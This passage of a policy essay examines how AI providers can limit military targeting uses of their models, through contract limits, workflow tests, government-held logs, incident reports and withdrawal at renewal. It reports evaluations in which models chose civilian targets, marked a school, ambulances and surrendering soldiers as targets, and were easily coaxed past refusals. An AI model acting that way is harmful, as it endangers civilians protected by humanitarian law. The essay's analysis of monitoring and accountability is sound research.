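None of these measures does much about weights that an army already has, such as the Llama weights behind ChatBIT. A provider of downloadable models has to make nearly all of the decision before release.

### No tailored targeting work for a unit that attacks civilians

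A provider should not customise a model for a military unit's targeting, or lend engineers to its targeting team, if there is a credible finding that the unit systematically violates humanitarian law. This work would involve the provider more directly in strikes, and because of the finding, it would know what kind of crime to expect and from whom. That involvement and knowledge together come close to meeting both thresholds for complicity.

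"Credible" could mean a court, an official inquiry, or two independent investigations that publish their evidence. "Systematic" should mean a pattern over several attacks, so the finding on Minab would not be enough by itself.

The limit matters now because, according to Biddle, a February 2026 contract amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American wars. Providers can also refuse tailored work without leaving the market. After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reports in *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Two months later, Google opened its general model to classified use.

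The best argument against the limit is that a unit with a bad record is the one that most needs better tools. If its staff hit clinics through carelessness, an engineer who connects the targeting system to a map of hospitals could save lives. The provider could make an exception for such work. But a commander who bombs clinics on purpose could use the same map to find them, so the exception should cover only units whose failures look like negligence.

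A lawful user would lose little. It would lose custom engineering only after a mistaken finding against it, and it could keep using the standard model while it contested the finding.

### No target nomination without time and data for checking

A model nominates a target when it proposes a place or person to attack, rather than answering a question about one analysts have already chosen. A provider should allow this only if the customer commits to having a person check each nomination, with enough time and a recent source that the model did not use. The system should also display the age of the record behind each nomination.

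The customer's staffing can then determine the number of nominations per day. If a headquarters has 20 checkers who work eight hours each, and a check takes half an hour, it can check up to 320 nominations a day. With 63 checkers, it can check about 1,000. If a headquarters has three checkers and requests 1,000 nominations a day, a provider that knows this also knows that most of them will go unchecked.

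This limit has more to do with a state's breach of the duty to take precautions than with war crimes. It mainly keeps the provider from contributing to harm, as the UN Guiding Principles use the term, and in some cases it also protects the provider against negligence claims.

An officer would object that some targets must be struck in less than half an hour. The limit should therefore exempt targets that people are watching live and that pose an immediate threat, such as a launcher about to fire. Checkers may also record checks they haven't properly done in order to keep up the rate, and no contract can entirely prevent this.

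Of the four limits, this one burdens a lawful user most, because the user would have to find more analysts or accept a shorter list. A force that can hit a thousand targets in a day can probably find 63 people, but they may not all have the right training.

### No removal of safeguards without a legal review

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a document released in September. OpenAI says this was draft wording that it rejected and that is not in the final contract. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whatever the final terms are, the request shows that a military customer may want a model that rarely refuses.

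A provider will often have a good reason to switch off some refusals for a military customer. A model that refuses to read about explosives is useless to a bomb-disposal team. But a provider that switches off all refusals may remove one that would have prevented unlawful help, such as a refusal to invent a military justification for striking a hospital. Waiving a normal safety rule for one customer also departs from the provider's ordinary terms, and courts have treated such departures as evidence against sellers.

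The provider should therefore have a lawyer review each request to remove refusals before it agrees. The lawyer would ask which refusals the customer wants removed, for what task, and what unlawful prompts the model might then answer. OpenAI has ample opportunity for this review because it controls its own safety software, but Google has little because it reportedly has to adjust its settings on request.

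Refusals are largely a crude safeguard. A model asked to summarise a target file usually cannot determine whether the building is a clinic, so it is likely to help with most unlawful strikes however cautious its settings are. The review is still worth having, because it requires someone at the company to find out what the customer is trying to do, and it leaves a record. Some executives may not want a record that could later prove what they knew, but avoiding it for that reason would bring them closer to wilful blindness.

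A lawful user would wait a few days or weeks for a change. The provider could shorten the wait by approving common requests in advance, such as permission to process classified documents.

### Suspension after defined kinds of notice

A provider that learns of a crime needs to be able to stop a continuing service. It should define in the contract what kind of notice leads to suspension, and suspend only the function and the unit concerned. Three kinds would cover most cases:

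- a court or official inquiry finds that a named unit is deliberately attacking civilians;
- logs, or a report from a cleared employee, connect the model with an unlawful attack, and the customer has not fixed the cause;
- the customer refuses to say, within an agreed period, whether the model played a part in a serious incident.

Newspaper reports and allegations in lawsuits would lead to questions, not to suspension. Under these terms, when accusations reached Anthropic in March 2026, it would have had to ask the Pentagon whether Claude had helped to put the school at Minab on the target list. If the Pentagon had not answered, Anthropic would then have suspended Claude's targeting functions, even though no one had shown that Claude was involved.

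Military planners will dislike this, with some reason. An enemy could fabricate evidence to trigger a suspension, and a software failure during a battle can kill people on both sides. Requiring an official finding or technical records makes fabrication harder, and functions such as missile warning can stay on during a suspension.

How much a suspension harms a lawful user also depends on whether the user has another supplier. Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's most sensitive systems in February 2026, according to Axios, so a sudden suspension could have done serious damage. Michael now calls the reliance on one model a mistake and wants several in use at once. Having several makes it safer for any one provider to suspend its service, but it also makes it easier for the Pentagon to continue the same strikes unless the other providers have similar terms.

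## Testing, monitoring and withdrawal

A provider that limits military use of its model has to check whether the model is fit for the uses it still allows, and later whether the customer is keeping to the limits. It can do part of this before delivery by giving the model a simulated war or a satellite photograph and recording which targets it picks.

### How models choose targets in tests

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three commercial models in a simulated air war, running 30 simulations with each. In each simulation, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from sending messages to bombing cities. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets and dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both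 soldiers and civilians.

The study has four measures. Two count the strikes on civilian and on dual-use targets in each simulation. The other two are the average and maximum expected civilian casualties for the targets struck. Drinkall estimated casualties for each of the ten civilian and dual-use targets by averaging the casualties from three real attacks. The estimates range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. If a model struck a power station (10), a railway station (30) and a hospital (210), its average would be about 83 and its maximum 210.

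| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average expected casualties, turns 1–4 | Average expected casualties, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

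Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' choices. If six countries each took three actions on each of 14 turns, they would make 252 choices, and Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes would be about 1.4 per cent of them. But an officer who knowingly ordered even one strike on a refugee camp would be committing a war crime. The rise in expected casualties over time is also worrying, because planning staffs may work with the same model through a long crisis. The ranking of the models is less certain, because with 30 simulations each, only Llama and Gemini differ clearly in their number of civilian strikes.

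These models are now old, and Drinkall presents the study mainly as a method. Strikes made up half the list, which may have encouraged violence, and no humans took the same test for comparison. The models also played the role of governments rather than targeting staffs.

For complicity, the study's biggest limitation is that its list correctly labelled a refugee camp. The study therefore measures whether a model will choose a target labelled as civilian. At Minab, military records listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a model that never chose a labelled school could still have passed that error on.

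Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) comes closer to the Minab problem and covers current models. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, set three kinds of task:

- marking targets in drone images of an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics;
- reporting whether people were visible during a drone survey, in which strikes followed the positive reports;
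- marking and ranking targets in real satellite images of the area around the Minab school.

EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Vals AI tested 14 models from eight developers. In the standard version of the Minab test, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never marked it in that version, though they sometimes did under other conditions. In drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers, all of which humanitarian law protects. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models named targets as soon as the testers asked. Refusals were generally unreliable.

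The OpenAI models made no mistakes in the standard Minab test, but a model that makes none in 32 trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 9 per cent. It would take roughly 300 trials without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, and that result would apply only to the picture tested. Models trained since February may also have had reports of the strike in their training data, which would make this school easier to recognise than others.

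Claude was working from the satellite images, which dated from 2024 and 2025, not from a ten-year-old record. A recent photograph is therefore a weak safeguard if the same model interprets it. A person has to examine the photograph, or at least a separate system that does not share the model's mistakes.

Vals AI did not measure accuracy in a deployed weapon, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in the American military's own systems, and it never asked a model to decide on a strike. The results therefore apply most directly to ordinary accounts (B), which a militia could open as easily as a student. Anthropic replied that the examples broke its rules and that it was developing further safeguards.

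Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) examines how well models can find people from scraps of information and write flight software for drones. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a set of simulated social-media posts that a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. In another, Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 per cent of simulated flights, but its success rate across all nine settings was only 20 per cent. Such tests help a company judge what a hostile user could achieve, but they do not show whether a lawful user's model would notice a school.

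### Testing the people and the model together

The tests that decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decision support, an omission Shoker and Dorsey call the testing gap. Bills on catastrophic AI risks, such as Illinois' SB315, rely on frameworks that have historically left these uses out too. Shoker and Dorsey also argue that testing the model alone would not be enough. They want tests of the whole workflow, including the data, screens, operators, chain of command and pace of work.

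An invented example shows why the workflow matters. Suppose 20 of 500 target files contain a hidden error, such as a school recorded as a barracks. Analysts working without a model find 16 of the errors and miss four. The model alone finds 14. When the analysts work with the model, they correct the 14 files it flags but trust it so much that they miss five of the other six errors, one more than they missed without it.

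This could have causes besides over-reliance. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One (2026) that models tend to enforce one linear style of reasoning. This can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. A school inside a former military compound is one such exception.

A provider cannot run a workflow test itself, because it has neither the operators nor their data, but it can make one a condition of delivery. The customer would hide known errors in old target files, have ordinary shifts work through the files at wartime speed, with and without the model, and report the error rates to the provider. The customer would repeat the test for each new version because, as War on the Rocks points out, generative models keep changing and testing them once before deployment is not enough.

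Shoker and Dorsey would go further and ask for proof before deployment that a system can operate within the law. That may be too strict if it means proof of reliability, which nobody could give for a targeting staff that uses no AI. A fairer requirement would be that the staff make fewer mistakes with the model than without it, and that the customer not offset the improvement by attacking more targets with less checking.

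### What a provider can see after delivery

A provider can see a lot of what users do on its own commercial service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a user linked to Iran who had Claude collect public information about US naval forces in the region and turn it into targeting recommendations. The material included a list of American personnel compiled from the captions of military photographs. Anthropic banned the account and shared what it knew with government authorities.

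Six further cases concerned weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A China-based user built software that ranked air-defence targets and, midway through the project, set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A Russian group worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human involvement.

Anthropic's rules forbid ordinary customers to do weapons work, so it could ban the customers behind these projects without working out whether any project would break humanitarian law. (A warship is ordinarily a lawful target in wartime, whoever attacks it.) It is much harder to judge a military customer whose contract allows operational planning.

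The bans ended Anthropic's help, but users kept what they had already gained from it. The group in Yemen had already test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the consultant did not affect the platform because it runs on local models. Some users also return after a ban. In one case involving virus research, the operator of a banned platform was back within days.

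Sellers see less of what a customer does on a shared cloud, but they sometimes see enough to investigate. In August 2025, the Guardian reported on an Israeli intelligence unit's recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft then began a new review with an outside law firm. The reviewers read Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff emails, but did not open the customer's files, which Microsoft's privacy commitments protect.

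On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that these records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions for a unit of the defence ministry but continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the intelligence unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the surveillance continued without Microsoft's services.

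Microsoft already held much of the relevant evidence and did not need to read its customer's files. Records of storage, services and engineers' work can show the scale and nature of a project, but not whether a particular phone call led to a particular air strike. They are therefore better for deciding whether to continue a contract than for establishing complicity in one attack.

Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington in April 2026 that it had no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deployed them on classified networks, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. It added that the Pentagon could test the models before deploying them. Newsday describes the 96-page filing as an attempt to rebut the government's claim that the company was a danger to its supply chain.

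The filing helped Anthropic argue that it could not sabotage the military, but it also implies that the company could not enforce its limits. Its bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons depended on the contract, on how it had trained the model and on the Pentagon's honesty. Scientific American asks whether Claude could be picking out people of interest inside Palantir's systems, much as Lavender does in Israel, a question Anthropic could not have answered from its own records.

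Anthropic could detect an Iranian user choosing American naval targets but not an American planner choosing Iranian ones. This difference comes from how Anthropic delivers the model as well as from secrecy. OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon, which includes security-cleared staff, suggests that a provider can negotiate for more visibility before it signs a contract. Little is publicly known about what those staff can see.

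### When monitoring creates knowledge

A provider's lawyers might advise it not to ask for more visibility, because usage records could help convict its executives if the company kept serving a unit that was deliberately bombing clinics. But refusing the records to avoid learning of such attacks may be wilful blindness.

Knowledge alone does not make a company complicit. It must also keep helping, so a company that is prepared to stop has much less to fear from what it learns. The advice to avoid keeping records makes most sense for a company that intends to continue regardless of what the records show.

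A claimant's lawyer searching millions of log entries will probably find one that looks like a warning in hindsight, even if no employee read it at the time. An unread entry gives nobody the knowledge that criminal law requires, but it could support a negligence claim that the company should have noticed it. A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which records it will review and how often, and then carrying out those reviews.

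Not knowing how its model was used can also hurt a provider. If records showed that planners used Claude only to summarise supply reports on the morning of the Minab strike, Anthropic could show that it did not contribute to the strike. Without such records, it cannot rebut the suspicion. Ignorance is an even weaker defence under the UN Guiding Principles.

The provider also needs someone who may lawfully receive classified information and has the authority to act on it. American companies with foreign owners often have committees of directors with security clearances to oversee their classified work. An AI provider could set up a similar committee with the power to end a project without telling uncleared colleagues why.

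### Influence as a security risk

A provider that asks for more visibility and control may lose its customer. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* notes that Anthropic was the first American company the government designated a supply-chain risk. The government made designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked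 the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's concern has some basis. Even without a switch, a provider trains every new version and decides how it will respond to military requests. A commander would want to know if a supplier had trained the model to withhold help in certain operations. But every company that updates its software has some influence over its product, so this reasoning could apply to nearly all of them.

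OpenAI's contract makes the government's position harder to understand. The Pentagon agreed to let OpenAI keep what appears to be more technical control than Anthropic said it had. This suggests that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's disagreement at least as much as to its influence, which is close to what the California court found. The government could answer that it can reasonably trust one supplier with control and not another, especially if the second has publicly refused the government's terms.

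The appeals court's ruling creates a conflict between two legal risks for a cautious provider. A remote switch would let the provider stop helping with a crime, but it would also be evidence that the provider could interfere with a military operation. The ruling does not forbid a provider to negotiate for monitoring or limits, but it makes such terms more attractive if the government keeps the records and controls the switch, while the provider gets reliable information and is free to withdraw.

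### Logs that the government holds

Logging every use of the model would give the fullest picture. It could work in four steps.

1. For each request, the targeting system records the unit, the model's version, the task, the age of the source material, the answer and what the reviewer did with it. It adds a reference number for any strike that follows.
2. The government stores these logs on its classified network, where the provider can neither read nor alter them.
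3. Independent auditors with security clearances examine a random sample, and every entry connected with a strike that reportedly killed civilians.
4. The auditors send the provider a short report without target names or locations. If they find evidence of a crime, they must also tell the provider's cleared committee.

The provider would learn how many targets its model nominated, how often reviewers rejected them, how long the checks took and whether the model contributed to a serious incident. Without supervising individual attacks, the provider could then see whether the customer was checking targets at the promised rate.

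The full check of serious incidents is necessary because sampling detects frequent errors much better than rare ones. Suppose a model nominates 1,000 targets a day and auditors read the entries for 50 of them. If one nomination in 100 has a serious error, the auditors have about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one in a day and a 97 per cent chance in a week. If only one in 1,000 has such an error, the chance in a week is about 30 per cent. These figures optimistically assume that the auditors recognise every error they see.

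Logs are useful only if someone can connect them to strikes. Airwars reports that after American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, the military claimed it could not tell whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning. The reference number in the first step is meant to fix this, but it has to stay with the target through both the provider's and the integrator's software.

The auditors may also lack independence. If the Pentagon can choose and dismiss them, they have a reason to report what it wants to hear. They would be more independent if the Pentagon and the provider appointed them jointly for fixed terms, and if they had a right to report to Congress. Even then, the government could delay a damaging report by classifying more of it than necessary.

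### Incident reports

Reports on serious incidents would be cheaper than a full audit. When a credible source reports that a strike killed civilians, the customer would have, say, 30 days to tell the provider which of three things was true:

- its model played no part in the attack;
- planners used it for another task, such as translation;
- it helped to nominate, rank or check the target.

In the third case, the report would also include the model's version and a description of any error. It could leave out the unit's name and the commander's reason for wanting to attack. Civil aviation has a more open version of this arrangement, in which aircraft manufacturers learn about faults in their products by helping official investigators examine crashes.

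Anthropic would have known from one such report whether it needed to investigate Claude's part at Minab. A provider should insist on these reports before any of the other measures, because they place little burden on a lawful user and address the largest gap in the provider's knowledge.

The customer could avoid the duty to report by recognising very few incidents. Human rights groups often count more civilian deaths than the Pentagon does, so the duty should begin when an outside body publishes a credible finding, not only when the Pentagon accepts one. A staff that has lost most of its civilian-harm specialists may also answer carelessly. The customer can also miss the deadline, as the Pentagon has shown by withholding its inquiry into Minab, but a missed deadline would at least be one of the agreed grounds for suspension.

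### Regular legal certification

The customer could also have a senior military lawyer certify every six months that the system, as its operators use it, allows them to verify targets and take feasible precautions. The certificate would cover the workflow test, the number of people checking targets and any serious incidents since the last certificate. A major new version of the model or a new task for it would require a new certificate.

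Many armed forces already do something similar for weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a legal review of new weapons and methods of warfare. The United States has not joined that treaty, but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. But these reviews normally happen before an army adopts a weapon, and lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises people needs one.

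A certificate would record that a named official had examined the current system and considered it lawful, which would give the provider better evidence than a general promise to obey the law. If the provider relied on the certificate and had no reason to doubt it, that would help show that the provider did not knowingly assist a crime.

Even with a lawyer's certificate, the government would still be judging itself. Shoker and Dorsey report that Hegseth has called safety and legal practices "operational risks" and ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps. A lawyer who fears for his job may sign too readily. Official safeguards can also fail, as they did in the Peruvian shootdowns. The lawyer should therefore attach the test results so that the provider's cleared staff can check whether they support the conclusion. A provider that kept relying on a certificate after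 learning that it was false would have no better defence than one that had never asked for a certificate.

### Leaving at renewal

A provider should be free to leave when the contract comes up for renewal, but should never cut off a model during an operation, when soldiers may depend on it to translate a warning or tell their own vehicles from the enemy's. A remote shutdown would also confirm the appeals court's fear.

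The provider would review the audit reports, incident reports and latest certificate before each renewal and decide which services to continue. It might renew the translation service but not the targeting work, or end both. It would give several months' notice before ending a service, because the Pentagon needed months to replace Claude.

In a fast war, waiting until a contract is up for renewal to withdraw can take far too long. If evidence of a crime arrives at a random point in a one-year contract, the average wait is six months. With a three-month contract, it is about 45 days, and US forces attacking at the pace of the Iran campaign would hit around 15,000 targets in that time. A provider that knew of systematic crimes and kept helping until renewal could be complicit in the later ones, and its promise not to leave early would be a poor defence.

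The contract therefore also needs a way to suspend particular functions before renewal. The government would have to do this itself on a classified network, by switching off target nomination for the unit concerned as soon as its current mission ended. The contract must define "operation" as a single mission. Otherwise, the Pentagon could treat a whole war as one operation and never reach a point where suspension is allowed. If the mission itself is criminal, commanders have a legal duty to stop it, and the provider's cleared committee should immediately report what it knows to them and to the inspector general. Meanwhile, the provider can withdraw its engineers from the targeting work and refuse to adapt the model further.

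A copy of the model may remain on the customer's computers after a contract ends. The contract can require the customer to delete it and have an auditor confirm the deletion. Otherwise, the provider must rely on the customer's word. The Pentagon said in September that it had removed Claude from Maven. Anthropic had no way to check this, according to its own account of what it can see.
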